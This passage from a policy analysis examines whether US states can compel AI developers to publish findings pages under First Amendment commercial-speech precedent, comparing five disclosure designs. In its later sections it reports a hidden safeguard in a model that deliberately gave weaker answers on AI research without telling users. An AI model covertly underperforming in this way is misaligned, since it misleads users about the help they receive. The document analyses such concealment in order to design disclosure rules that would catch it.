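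xAI appealed. California's Attorney General calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, writes that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. xAI has also sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to IAPP's *xai v bonta a constitutional clash for training data transparency* (2026). A state that required a findings page should expect a challenge.

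Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit had ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court divided the disclosures into three groups:

- Companies must still report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these as commercial speech and applied the intermediate standard.
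- The state probably can't make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, because these concern other people's conduct.
- It probably can't make them publish reports on climate-related financial risk either, because these involve predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

Judge Bennett, one of the three judges, would have gone further. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Bennett thought emissions data didn't become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. Like the rulings on X and xAI, this one was preliminary, and the losing side could still ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court.

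### A score, a judgement and a warning

A state could probably require a developer to publish a test score. Mythos 5's 54% on self-harm conversations, for example, is a fact about a product Anthropic sells, and it is more closely connected to a sale than a company's emissions are. A state could probably also require the developer to publish an outside tester's score, despite the ruling on suppliers' emissions, because the tester measured the developer's own model.

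The state could better defend a separate disclosure requirement by arguing that it informs customers. These courts allow more regulation of commercial speech because such speech informs potential buyers. A member of the public who fears an epidemic is the best reader to write the disclosure for, but that person's interests are a weaker basis for defending the requirement in court.

A rule requiring developers to publish a judgement on whether catastrophic risk is acceptable would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. It would compel a prediction on a contested subject, using the state's categories, much like the climate-risk reports in Sanchez. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked a California rule that made online services assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The court found that the rule "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State", as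 quoted by AEI. That concern is weaker for an AI developer, which would be assessing its own model rather than other people's speech, but the objection to compelled predictions remains. This objection could also threaten the parts of SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts that require summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments.

A law requiring developers to disclose their past decisions is probably legally safer than one requiring them to disclose their opinions. For example, the statement "We treated this model as having reached CB-1" describes something Anthropic did under its own framework. Smith accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, but did not accept this for its opinions about those policies or its reasons for them. Sokhansanj and Arnold likewise advise legislators to ask for facts and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of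 a contested issue.

Following this advice would make the page less useful. On the sample page for Mythos 5, the entries on confidence and on the risk of catastrophe are among the most informative, but they would be the hardest for a state to compel. A page of numbers and dates would be legally safe but encourage the box-ticking critics expect. One compromise is to require the facts and include an optional box headed "Developer's assessment". A developer could leave it blank, but an empty box beside a result near a weapons threshold would attract attention.

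The third possibility is a warning in the state's own words, such as "This model could help terrorists make a biological weapon". Smith's opinion treats warnings on retail products as commercial speech, so the state might avoid strict scrutiny. But experts disagree about how much current models help with the physical steps, and a court could easily compare the warning to the one on acrylamide. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest judges may be warier of disclosures that make a product seem harmful or undercut the company's own message. The state could more safely write the neutral parts of the page, such as the headings and the line that refers readers to the full card.

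Whichever of these it chose, the legislature would need evidence that readers are missing serious findings. In Sanchez, California also said it was preventing misleading speech, and the court rejected that argument because the record didn't show that companies routinely misled people. The National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) adds that the court saw encouraging voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to requiring the climate-risk reports. AI developers could make the same argument, since their system cards already include far more than the law requires. To answer them, a state would have to trace findings through many cards and count how often serious ones are missing from the launch post and the summary.

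### Five designs compared

The assessments in this table assume that each design covers only the largest developers.

| Design | Cost | How a developer could evade it | Enforcement | First Amendment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary template | Very low | Ignore it, or skip awkward rows | None, unless an entry is misleading | None |
| Required summary page with fixed fields | Low | Write bland entries or drop tests | Easy: anyone can spot a blank or check a score against the card | Low for facts, high for compulsory judgements |
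| Liability for buried disclosure | Low until somebody sues, then high | Feature everything, so that nothing stands out | Slow, uncertain and after the event | Low if limited to misleading statements |
| Separate notice filed with an agency | Low for the developer, but the agency needs expert staff | Decide that no trigger applies | Good if the agency can demand records | Much like the summary page |
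| Summary written or checked by an outside auditor | High, with possible delays to release | Pick a friendly auditor or narrow its task | Good if the auditor is independent | Uncertain if the developer must publish the auditor's opinions |

A rule requiring developers to file with an agency would still be subject to the First Amendment, since the reports in the X case also went to the state. Liability for misleading statements is probably the compulsory design least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it is closest to the misleading advertising for which the Supreme Court developed the Zauderer test. Requiring an auditor's summary would be easier to defend if the auditor published it, because the developer would not have to present someone else's opinion in its own document.

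### The hidden safeguard under each design

Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research is a hard test for all five designs because it wasn't a dangerous-capability finding and Anthropic had already disclosed it in the card.

A voluntary template would have covered the safeguard only if it had a row for measures that users can't see, and few people would have thought to include one before June 2026. Anthropic would probably have filled in such a row truthfully, because it described the safeguard quite openly in the card. A more secretive developer could have left the row out.

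A page required by law would need the same row, but developers could not skip it. Even the sample page for Mythos 5 would have left out the safeguard, because its safeguard entry covers only protections against biological misuse. A separate yes-or-no question would work better: "Does the model ever give deliberately weaker answers without telling the user?" Anthropic would have had to answer "Yes" at launch. It might not have launched the safeguard in that form, given how quickly it backed down once people noticed.

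Liability is the only one of the five that did not require anyone to foresee hidden safeguards. Anthropic had promised in the launch post to discuss each new safeguard and then left one out, so a customer could have argued that the post was misleading. But a court would probably have ruled years after Anthropic fixed the problem. The threat of a lawsuit would have helped mainly if it had led a lawyer to compare the post with the card before publication.

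A notice to an agency would have helped customers least, because they would have learned nothing from it unless the agency published it. Officials concerned with catastrophic risk might even have welcomed the safeguard, since Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up less careful developers.

An auditor told to compare the launch post and the executive summary with the card could have found in an afternoon that they left out the safeguard. If Anthropic had asked only whether the card was complete, an auditor could have approved it, because the card described the safeguard.

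The least burdensome combination that would have worked is a required page with the yes-or-no question, backed by liability for misleading launch posts. The auditor's comparison would also be useful, and Illinois could add it at little extra cost to the annual audits that begin in 2028.
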